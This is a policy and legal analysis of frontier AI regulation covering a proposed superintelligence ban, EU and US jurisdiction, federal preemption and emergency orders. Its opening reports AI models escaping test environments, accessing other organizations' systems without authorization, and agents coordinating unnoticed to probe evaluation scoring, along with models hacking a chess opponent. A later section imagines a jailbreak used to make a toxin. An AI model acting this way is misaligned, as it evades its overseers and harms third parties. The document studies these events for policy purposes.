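The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was one of several similar incidents. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI later acknowledged that its models, which had broken out of an isolated test environment, had also accessed four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had accessed three organizations' systems without authorization during outside evaluations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration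 error gave it internet access.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated their actions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Sanders was using the incident to argue for his bill, but METR, an organization that tests AI models, investigated independently and confirmed that the agents had coordinated on a large scale. It concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation's scoring worked.

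Earlier evidence for this kind of behavior came mostly from experiments. For example, the California Assembly committee's paper described models that hacked an opposing chess program when they were losing. After July, it was no longer a merely possible risk that agents would leave a test environment, break into other companies' computers and work together without their developer noticing.

The incidents did not show that an AI agent can kill large numbers of people or stay beyond its developer's control for long. They happened during tests, and at least one test had prompted the models to attempt hacking. They do make a much larger attack more plausible, because it would probably begin with the same steps, but nobody can say how much more plausible.

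In this case, a regulator limited to observed risks could have acted as soon as the companies disclosed the breaches, and the delay would have done relatively little harm. Under the graded approach, a regulator could have ordered audits of test environments earlier, based on the experiments. Disclosure rules alone would not have been enough, because a developer can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. An auditor might have found the gap in the developer's monitoring first.

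Suspension would have been harder to justify. An official would have needed evidence that a similar breach was about to cause catastrophic harm, and the July disclosures did not provide it.

### A trial of help with biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. The Assembly committee describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialized training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens, and methods for making them, within an hour. But the students never tried to make anything, and no comparison group did the exercise without chatbots.

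A randomized trial in 2025 came closer to measuring marginal risk. Researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Some could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

With groups of nearly equal size, those figures correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The trial found no benefit, but it could not rule out that AI nearly doubles a novice's chance of success. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, though these differences could be due to chance.

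The trial used models from mid-2025, so the result may not apply to those on sale in December 2026. It also didn't test how much AI can help trained biologists. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported in August that researchers had used AI to develop new viruses. That shows what experts can do with AI, but not whether a novice could do the same.

The trial weakens the case for suspending a mid-2025 model on the grounds that it helps novices. The risk is still more than merely possible, because the models' test scores are evidence of dangerous knowledge. A regulator following the graded approach would ask for another trial with current models and more participants, then relax or tighten its requirements based on the result.

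### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further than the graded approach by permanently banning a kind of AI that does not yet exist. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) calls superintelligence "theoretical", and nobody has observed the harm that the bill is meant to prevent.

The definition in Sanders and Casar's bill to ban artificial superintelligence changed during September. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The version they introduced requires a system to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.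 Under the first wording, a prosecutor might have argued that some existing models already qualified.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify the system's own functions. Existing models have deceived people in tests, so this provision, read broadly, could cover ordinary chatbots.

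The bill's separate pause on advanced AI development would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready to regulate it. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure that the department's secretary would adjust every year. During the pause, developers could not train or modify these systems or deploy unreleased ones. Many existing models exceed that level, so the pause would affect systems that nobody considers superintelligent. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

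Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would regulate. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and opposes taking the gamble. Another supporter, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present path, though he speaks only for himself. If he is right, a government that waited to observe the harm could not correct its mistake.

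Sanders argues the companies have admitted the danger. His office notes that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, but says none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Casar told reporters that no other industry sets its own rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

Opponents worry that China would continue while American companies stopped. The bill would direct the United States to seek an international ban, but the domestic pause would not depend on one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

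The case for the ban rests on three claims. The first is that companies will build AI that surpasses people in most fields, which has some support from the steady improvement of their models. The second is that the companies might lose control of such AI. The 2026 incidents are evidence for this, but they involved weaker systems that the companies were testing. The third is that such a system could destroy or disempower humanity, and this still depends almost entirely on argument.

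Under the graded approach, the first two claims would justify disclosure and audits, but the third would not yet justify a permanent ban. Supporters can reply that this approach was designed for mistakes that a government survives. Their argument is strongest for the ban, which would impose little burden while no company was close to building such a system. It is weaker for the pause, which would immediately impose a large burden on models whose risks a regulator could still audit one by one.

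## Territory, federal and state power, and agency authority

A regulator may have strong evidence that a model is dangerous and still have no power over the company that built it. The company may be in another country, the power may belong to a different level of government, or the regulator may be relying on an old statute that does not cover AI.

### Foreign developers on the EU market

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a law that covered only European companies would miss nearly all of them. Article 2 of the AI Act therefore covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free. A San Francisco company that lets customers in Lyon download its model, or use it through an app, has placed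 it on the EU market, regardless of where it trained the model.

Before placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, a non-EU provider must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. Providers of open models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in worldwide sales could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million, even if only €1 billion of those sales were in the EU.

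A company that finds these terms too burdensome can keep a model out of the EU. If it has clearly ruled out use there, and another firm builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that firm counts as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. It then takes on the provider's duties, even though it may know little about how the model was trained.

Models used only inside a company are harder for regulators to reach. The EU AI Act's preamble says that a company does not place a model on the market by using it for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lab in California could therefore use a model to help design its successor without having any obligations under the EU Act for that use. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use more broadly. The House of Representatives text requires a large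 developer's safety framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend that use.

The American bill is less clear about foreign companies. It covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which should include a Chinese company that sells access to American customers. But American courts presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress clearly says so, and in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce was not enough. The bill probably would not cover a company that trains a model in Shenzhen and has no American customers.

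The EU's market test does little to stop the EU's mandate from growing. If the EU adds a duty, foreign companies must accept it or give up their European customers. The test excludes only conduct with no link to the EU market, leaving it to other governments.

### State laws and out-of-state developers

American state laws cover out-of-state companies in much the same way. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer without mentioning the state, and New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, applied to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

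Because the Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, courts do not let a state discriminate against outside businesses or burden that trade far out of proportion to the local benefit. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. On that reasoning, New York could probably require a San Francisco company to publish a safety framework if it offers its model to New Yorkers. The state's legal case would be weaker if it tried to control how the company trained a model that nobody in New York used.

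States may also lack the staff to use the power they have, and in practice this may limit them more than the Constitution does. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubts that New York's Department of Financial Services can regulate Californian software companies as rigorously as the US Department of Commerce could. He praises the audit provisions in Illinois's law but thinks the state cannot run a complex auditing program for companies elsewhere. He expects auditors there to compete by being easy to deal with, because they will depend on the companies to pay their fees.

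### Military, national-security and research exclusions

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. The word "exclusively" matters because the same model often has civilian customers too. If a lab sells a model to banks and a defense ministry, the lab still has its usual duties as the model's provider, but the Act does not govern what the ministry does with it. If the ministry later lends its system to the police, the Act applies to that use.

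The exclusion mentions AI systems, while the duties on systemic risk apply to models. To avoid those duties, a company that built a large model for a single defense ministry would have to argue either that the exclusion also covers models or that the company never placed the model on the market.

Two exclusions cover research. The first applies to systems and models that developers create and use solely for scientific research. The second applies to research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The second could leave a serious gap, since thieves can steal a model before its release and a model can escape during testing. The gap is smaller for models above the compute threshold, because the duty to notify the Commission applies well before release.

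In the US, the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 exclude "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. If the Pentagon lawfully used a model in a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of equipment abroad, the developer's safety framework would not have to cover that use. It would still have to cover the risk that criminals might use the same model for a similar attack. The FRONTIER Act has no general exemption for research, so a university that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would count as a frontier developer, though it could share the model with outside evaluators without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

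The national-security exclusion is one of the firmest limits on the EU regulator, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Commission could not remove it by a delegated act, and even the Parliament and Council could do little to narrow it without a treaty change. Defense ministries and national parliaments instead decide how to supervise military AI, usually with less information made public.

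### Building models and using them

The U.S. Congress can override state law on most matters that affect interstate trade. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating" the development of a model, while leaving states free to regulate the use of models.

Bullock writes that the draft defines development to cover what a developer does before deployment, such as choosing training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use or deploy AI. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft would also leave common-law remedies in place, so an injured person could still sue for negligence.

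Suppose a state passes a law on companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. The law requires companies to remind users every hour that they are talking to software, train the underlying model not to encourage suicide, and test it before release. The reminder would survive because it concerns use, but a court would probably strike down the training and testing duties because they concern development.

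The state could try again with a law that bans companies from offering a chatbot that encourages suicide. This law would regulate what a company offers to the public, though the company might have to retrain its model to comply. If courts accepted it, the split would restrict how states word their laws more than what those laws can achieve. Developers would argue that any rule they can satisfy only by retraining a model is a rule about development.

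Commentators disagreed about whether state chatbot laws would be preserved. DLA Piper expected state laws on companion bots to remain unaffected. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* agreed that a law about how companies offer chatbots would be easier to preserve, but found it harder to say where development ends if the law required changes to training, testing or design. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raised the same question.

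Updates make the line between development and deployment even harder to draw, because companies keep retraining models that are already on sale. The draft defined development as work done before deployment, so a state might have been free to regulate the March update of a model released in January. The developer could answer that the updated version was a new model, which had not yet been deployed when the work was done.

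Some people hoped the draft would displace only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which it would have replaced with similar federal duties. Bullock thought this would be a reasonable trade but that a court would probably read the clause more broadly. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles its meaning. Trahan's own office said the draft would also preempt a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

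### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The July bill replaced this general split with a list of subjects. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. California's training-data law would probably still apply under this version, because its disclosures are not about catastrophic risk.

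Part of the old split remains in a clause that protects state power over the use of AI. States may regulate deployers and users as long as they impose no substantive obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". The chatbot law above would fail this condition because it includes a training duty. It still should not be preempted, because preventing suicide is not one of the three preempted subjects and the law therefore does not need the clause's protection. But a developer could cite the condition as evidence that Congress wanted to keep states out of training altogether. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the condition does not preempt anything by itself.

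The word "new" is also unclear. If it means obligations that states create after the bill passes, SB 53 would stay in force. The sponsors evidently meant the clause to cover SB 53, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law it targets. A court that gave more weight to the text than to the summary might disagree with them.

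The bill leaves unclear whether states could regulate models below the federal compute threshold. Section 9 refers to "an AI model" of any size, but its rules on transparency and audits depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier model. The model in the hypothetical university trial helped novices make a pathogen but fell below the federal threshold. On a literal reading of section 9, California could require its developer to publish a safety framework. The developer would argue that Congress chose the words "an AI model" to stop states from regulating models of any size. If the literal reading prevailed, each increase in the federal threshold would let states regulate more models.

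States would also keep control of their own purchasing. California could refuse to buy AI systems from any company that did not undergo an audit stricter than the federal one. A large state is a valuable customer, so some developers might accept audits that the state could not legally require.

### Ceilings and floors

Under the July bill, states could not add to the federal duties in its three subjects. Under Trahan's November summary, federal law would instead set a minimum, and more protective state laws would stand. Without the full text, the exact test for comparing state and federal laws is still unknown.

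Utah's HB 286 shows how much depends on the choice. The bill, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes its main provisions. The bill died in the state senate, but the table shows what would probably happen if Utah passed it after Congress enacted either federal version.

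| Provision of HB 286 | Ceiling in the July bill | Floor in the November summary |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Utah could not enforce it | Stands if it is stricter than the federal framework duty |
| Child protection plan for popular chatbots | Stands, because the bill spares laws that protect minors | Stands |
| Incident reports within 15 days | Utah could not enforce it | Gives way where the federal deadline is 72 hours |
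| Whistleblowers' right to sue | Stands, because it is outside the three subjects | Stands |

The July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, so they would depend heavily on state law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes this omission.

A floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but cover fewer kinds of incident than the federal law. A court could compare the laws as a whole, or keep the state's deadline and apply the federal list of incidents. The federal health privacy rule, which has preempted weaker state laws for two decades, reduces this problem by requiring comparison of individual provisions and defining what makes one stricter, such as giving patients more access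 to their own records. The full text of Trahan's bill could do the same.

A ceiling stops states from expanding mandates in the three subjects and leaves that decision to Congress, while a floor allows any state to go further. Under a floor, a company with customers across the country might have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, because building a separate model for each state would be expensive. The limits in the federal bill would still bind federal officials, but they would no longer determine how much regulation a developer faces.

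### Industry, privacy advocates and state legislators

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, wants one national standard. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the benefits of section 9, which covers three subjects and a small number of companies.

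*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a December 1 debate between CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), and Fiefia. Schruers said the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". He warned that conflicting rules could lead some services to withdraw from certain states, citing laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they can keep to do so.

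Schruers' example is a real conflict, but it comes from online safety law, which the July bill would largely leave to the states. The frontier laws differ much less. Bullock calls the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois substantially identical. The case for a ceiling is therefore weakest in the subjects where the bill would impose one, though the states' laws could diverge in future.

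Butler thinks Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. He argues that it would then need no special preemption clause, because courts already set aside a state law when a company can't obey both it and a federal law.

Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states. His own bill went further, but he says states have had to act because Congress has not. He was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a June letter opposing the preemption clause in the Great American AI Act. They predicted that the industry would "weaponize" the clause in court to strike down state laws. At the December debate he was still criticizing the three-year freeze in the June draft. Section 9 of the July bill is worse for the states on this point because it has no end date.

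### Limiting the states without a new regulator

Other attempts to restrict state power included no federal mandate. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years. The New York Law Journal (2025) noted that this would have covered laws meant to reduce bias, ensure accuracy or promote transparency. The bill exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt. Hung (2026) criticizes the clause because it applied even to state laws that did not conflict with any federal rule, and because it put no other oversight in their place.

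Supporters in the Senate offered to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove it. Most of the limits described above move a decision from one body to another. The moratorium would have left nobody responsible for writing AI-specific rules for ten years, unless Congress acted, and so would have stopped any expansion of regulation during that time.

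President Trump then tried to achieve some of this on his own. Executive Order 14365 created the task force to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over from a federal broadband program after they had paid for building networks. A president can direct government lawyers and attach some conditions to grants, but he can't repeal a state law, so the task force still has to persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute.

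The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement also relies on existing federal law. According to Broadband Breakfast, the statement describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal law. But the commission's general statute bans unfair and deceptive business practices and has no provisions on AI. A state law that forced companies to deceive customers might conflict with that statute, but a duty to test software for discrimination does not obviously conflict with it. A policy statement also doesn't bind courts.

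Pressure from the administration may work without a court victory. Colorado replaced its AI Act while suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were still pending. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent before it died in the Senate. Neither state's legislators had to back down, and they may have had other reasons for doing so. But the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can narrow a mandate even if the president cannot override it.

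### Loper Bright and major questions

The FTC's statement raises the more general question of how far an agency can stretch a statute that Congress wrote for something else. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, federal courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Herring fishermen had challenged a rule that made them pay for the federal observers on their boats, because the statute let the government require observers but did not say these boats had to pay for them. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They can consider the agency's view, especially on technical matters, but they don't have to accept it. Congress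 can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" standards, and judges then check whether the agency stayed within that grant.

The major questions doctrine adds a stricter test for agency decisions of great economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act for a plan to shift electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The Supreme Court required "clear congressional authorization" for the plan and found none. An agency that used a general consumer or trade law to license every frontier model would probably face the same objection.

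Under these doctrines, courts would allow the Under Secretary considerable discretion in updating the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for safety frameworks, because the bill tells her to update them as she "determines to be necessary or appropriate". The bill gives no one similar discretion to define "foreseeable" or "evading control". If an official stretched those terms to cover a shopping agent that ignored a command to stop, a judge could reject the interpretation without first finding it unreasonable.

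Bullock saw the same problem in the June draft, which did not say clearly what would happen to a developer whose safeguards an auditor found inadequate. He thought recent court decisions made it risky for the agency to rely on its general rulemaking power to create a penalty, so he wanted Congress to write one into the statute.

### The Defense Production Act reporting rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 tested how far the president's powers extend under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to get American industry to supply the Korean War. The Act lets the president collect information from companies when he considers this necessary or appropriate for carrying it out. Before the order, presidents had used this power to survey suppliers of military goods.

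The 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require companies training very large AI models to report their training plans, how they protected the models' parameters, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule would also have covered large computing clusters and required companies to report their plans for the next six months. The department had not adopted a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

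No court ruled on whether the Act allowed this. In the government's favor, the armed forces use AI, officials need to know what the industry can supply, and the Act gives the president wide discretion to gather information. Critics replied that the Act concerns the production of defense goods. A chatbot's ability to help an amateur make a toxin has little to do with whether the Pentagon can buy enough software, and a permanent reporting duty looks more like safety regulation than a survey.

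After *Loper Bright*, a judge would have decided independently what the Act's purposes include, but would have had to respect the discretion the Act grants. The training plans and cluster reports fit those purposes best, and the safety test results are more doubtful. The major questions doctrine would probably not have blocked the rule, because the rule made a few large companies file reports without restricting what they could do. If the department had used the same section to forbid a model's release, it would almost certainly have lost, since a power to collect information does not include a power to ban products.

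Under these doctrines, a stronger power requires a clearer statute, much as it requires stronger proof under the graded approach to evidence. A court could strike down a ban that no statute clearly authorizes, even if the evidence of danger was overwhelming. Agencies can avoid this problem by asking for voluntary cooperation. The White House considered a mandatory review of powerful models before release, but in June 2026 it set up a voluntary program instead.

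Within a year of the revocation, California and New York had taken up the mandate by enacting reporting duties for models above the same 10^26 threshold. These duties are narrower in some ways, since they focus on published frameworks and incidents instead of quarterly training plans. But because they are statutes, a president cannot revoke them unilaterally.

The federal government has used old statutes despite doubts about them. Bullock describes the export-control directive of June 2026, which blocked foreigners' access to an Anthropic model, as a use of "potentially legally questionable" powers not designed for frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act would restrict such uses by making its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other statute could authorize such a limit unless it expressly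 referred to that section, and a developer could ask a court to block an order that broke this rule.

Whether the restriction applies depends on why officials issued the order. If they limited access to a model mainly to keep it from a foreign government, and catastrophic risk was not a substantial part of their reasoning, they could still rely on export-control law. A developer that suspected a pretext would have to prove it in court, probably without access to the classified evidence.

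## Emergency orders and the conditions that end them

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only federal route for stopping a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. It gives the Secretary of Commerce the strongest power in the bill and sets detailed limits on that power. Following a hypothetical order through the House of Representatives text shows how the power and its limits work together.

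### An order from the first day to the last

Suppose a very large developer called Northfield sells a model that refuses to help with biological weapons. The independent organization that verifies Northfield's safeguards discovers a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around the refusals, and learns that a group is using it to make a toxin. The organization concludes that the risk is imminent, so it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

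The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can act without her agreement. Normally he must also give Northfield notice and a chance to fix the problem. He can skip this step if the danger is too close to wait, but he must explain why in writing.

The Secretary then serves a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect at once. The bill lets him suspend the whole model or restrict only particular users, uses or channels. He cuts off the public's access to the model's biology functions but not hospitals' access. The order must describe the source of the risk, set a timetable for compliance and state the criteria for lifting the order. He writes that he will lift it once outside testers have made 1,000 attempts to get past a new filter and fewer than five attempts have succeeded.

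| Day | What happens | Rule in section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect | It lapses after 45 days at most |
| 3 | Four congressional committees have a copy | The Secretary has three days to send it |
| 10 | Northfield applies for a hearing | This is the last day to apply |
| 40 | The Secretary upholds the order | He must rule within 30 days of the application |
| 42 | He issues a final order | It needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days |
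| 132 | He renews it | He must make a new finding on current facts |
| 180 | The filter passes, and Northfield asks him to lift the order | He has 14 days to answer |
| 194 | He lifts it | He must do so once the stated criteria are met |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show Northfield the information he relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase. In federal contracting, where agencies use the same standard to suspend suppliers, it means enough information for a reasonable belief, a much lower standard than "more likely than not". The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision on his own order.

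Northfield can't get an independent review until the final order on day 42, unless it claims the law itself is unconstitutional. Once the order is final, Northfield can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which has to set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. Northfield now has the harder task, because the court can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Ignoring the order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

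The deadlines are strict for the Secretary too. If he had not ruled on Northfield's application by day 45, the provisional order would have lapsed. He could not then have issued a final order, which requires a provisional one in force, or a second provisional order on the same facts. A missed deadline could therefore put a dangerous model back on sale.

### Writing a termination condition

Under Section 8, an emergency order can end on a set date or when a stated condition is met. The Secretary must lift an order early if the order's own criteria are met or if lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk.

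The Secretary writes the criteria, and the bill sets no standard for them. A court can check whether Northfield has passed its filter test. If the order had instead said "until the model is safe", Northfield could hardly have proved that it had met the condition, and the Secretary could have refused almost any application.

A company might meet precise criteria without fixing the underlying problem. Northfield might tune its filter to the 1,000 test attempts while other jailbreaks still worked, and the Secretary would still have to lift the order. He could issue another if those jailbreaks counted as materially different facts. A cautious official would probably prefer vague criteria for this reason. Congress could instead require measurable criteria and let the Secretary replace a test that had proved inadequate, subject to court review.

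An order can also cover models other than the one that prompted it. Unless the Secretary says otherwise, it covers every modified version of that model and any model the developer later trains in substantial part on its outputs. The provision does not require those later models to exceed 10^26 operations. If Northfield used the suspended model to write training data for a small customer-service chatbot, the order would apply to the chatbot without any finding that it was dangerous.

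### Renewals without a cap

The Secretary can renew a final order for "one or more successive periods" of up to 90 days, and the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. A final order and four renewals could last up to 450 days (5 × 90). If a full 45-day provisional order came first, the model could be off the market for up to 495 days.

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan has already been through almost the same sequence. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order a power plant to run during an emergency. Orders that may conflict with environmental rules expire after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew them. Consumers Energy had planned for years to close the Campbell plant, and Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator had approved its replacement. On May 23, 2025, shortly before the closing date, the Secretary ordered the plant to stay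 open. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025) cites a shortage of electricity and generating facilities in parts of the Midwest as his reason.

Four more orders followed. According to a challenge by Michigan's attorney general, Nessel (2026), the fifth ran until August 16, 2026, 450 days after the first. CBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping west Michigan coal plant open* reports that keeping the plant open had cost about $259 million by September. The law firm Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) counts more than 40 such orders and extensions across the country since May 2025. Earlier governments had used the power sparingly, mostly for wars, storms and equipment failures.

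A federal appeals court struck down the first 90-day order on September 11, 2026, 476 days after the Secretary issued it. Michigan had to ask the department to reconsider before it could sue, and the department rejected its arguments on September 8, 2025, after the order's 90 days were over. Even after the court's ruling, the plant did not have to close immediately because the government could seek a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'*.

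Section 8 should work faster. It directs courts to expedite cases "to the greatest possible extent", and a developer can sue over each renewal. The Secretary must base each new finding on the facts at the time, so he could not copy the previous one if Northfield had since installed a better filter. But a company that won after a year would still have lost a year's sales, and its model might be obsolete.

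### What makes a risk imminent

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material, so "present or impending" describes the risk, not when the harm would occur. A model that might help someone build a weapon in five years poses a foreseeable risk today. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary suspend any model that posed a catastrophic risk, and the word "imminent" would add almost nothing.

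Government lawyers could cite *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated soil, as precedent for this reading. The Supreme Court said that an "imminent" danger under federal waste law must be present now, though its effects might come later, so buried chemicals can meet the test years before anyone falls ill.

Northfield's lawyers would cite *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), in which three D.C. Circuit judges agreed that the emergency power requires an identified risk of a substantial shortfall "that calls for immediate action". *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) highlights the judges' warning that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions". The D.C. Circuit would also hear appeals over section 8.

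The ruling might not apply fully to AI. The judges relied partly on the states' control of power generation, which goes back almost a century, and concluded that the department could step in only when the states could not or would not. States have no comparable tradition of controlling AI models. The FRONTIER Act also has its own definition of "imminent", which judges would interpret for themselves under *Loper Bright*.

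The Michigan ruling doesn't require officials to wait for a blackout, so a forecast can be enough. The difficulty is showing that the forecast leaves no time for anything slower. Three kinds of evidence might reach the Secretary:

- **Chat logs show a group growing a pathogen with the model's help.** This should satisfy a court on either reading.
- **A controlled trial shows that a model greatly helps novices, and the developer will let anyone download it next week.** Nobody may be planning an attack yet, but the developer could not recall the copies. A court could reasonably find that this calls for immediate action.
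- **A trend line suggests that the developer's next model will have the same ability in a year.** This would probably fail under the Michigan test, because a year leaves time for an audit or a new rule.

Congress could write this distinction into the definition. Federal mine safety law defines an imminent danger as one that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm before anyone can remove it. A similar test would let the Secretary stop a release planned for next week but not act on a trend alone.

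Benjamin Chagnon, who argued the Michigan case for environmental groups, said that a driver who sees a red light ahead should try the regular brake before the emergency brake, Canary Media reported. The July bill gives the government few milder powers to try first, because inadequate safeguards alone do not let it order improvements. An official who honestly thinks the model is unsafe therefore has a strong reason to call the risk imminent.

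Trahan's November version includes a power to order corrections, which would reduce that pressure. But if its power to pause a model doesn't require imminent harm, it may make pauses too easy to order, because a pause does the developer as much damage whichever section authorizes it.

### The June 2026 directive

The government has already cut off access to a frontier model without any law like section 8. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter covering its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a letter tells a company that it needs an export license for something it could previously supply without one. Mayer Brown's legal summary, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the step unprecedented.

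An order required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

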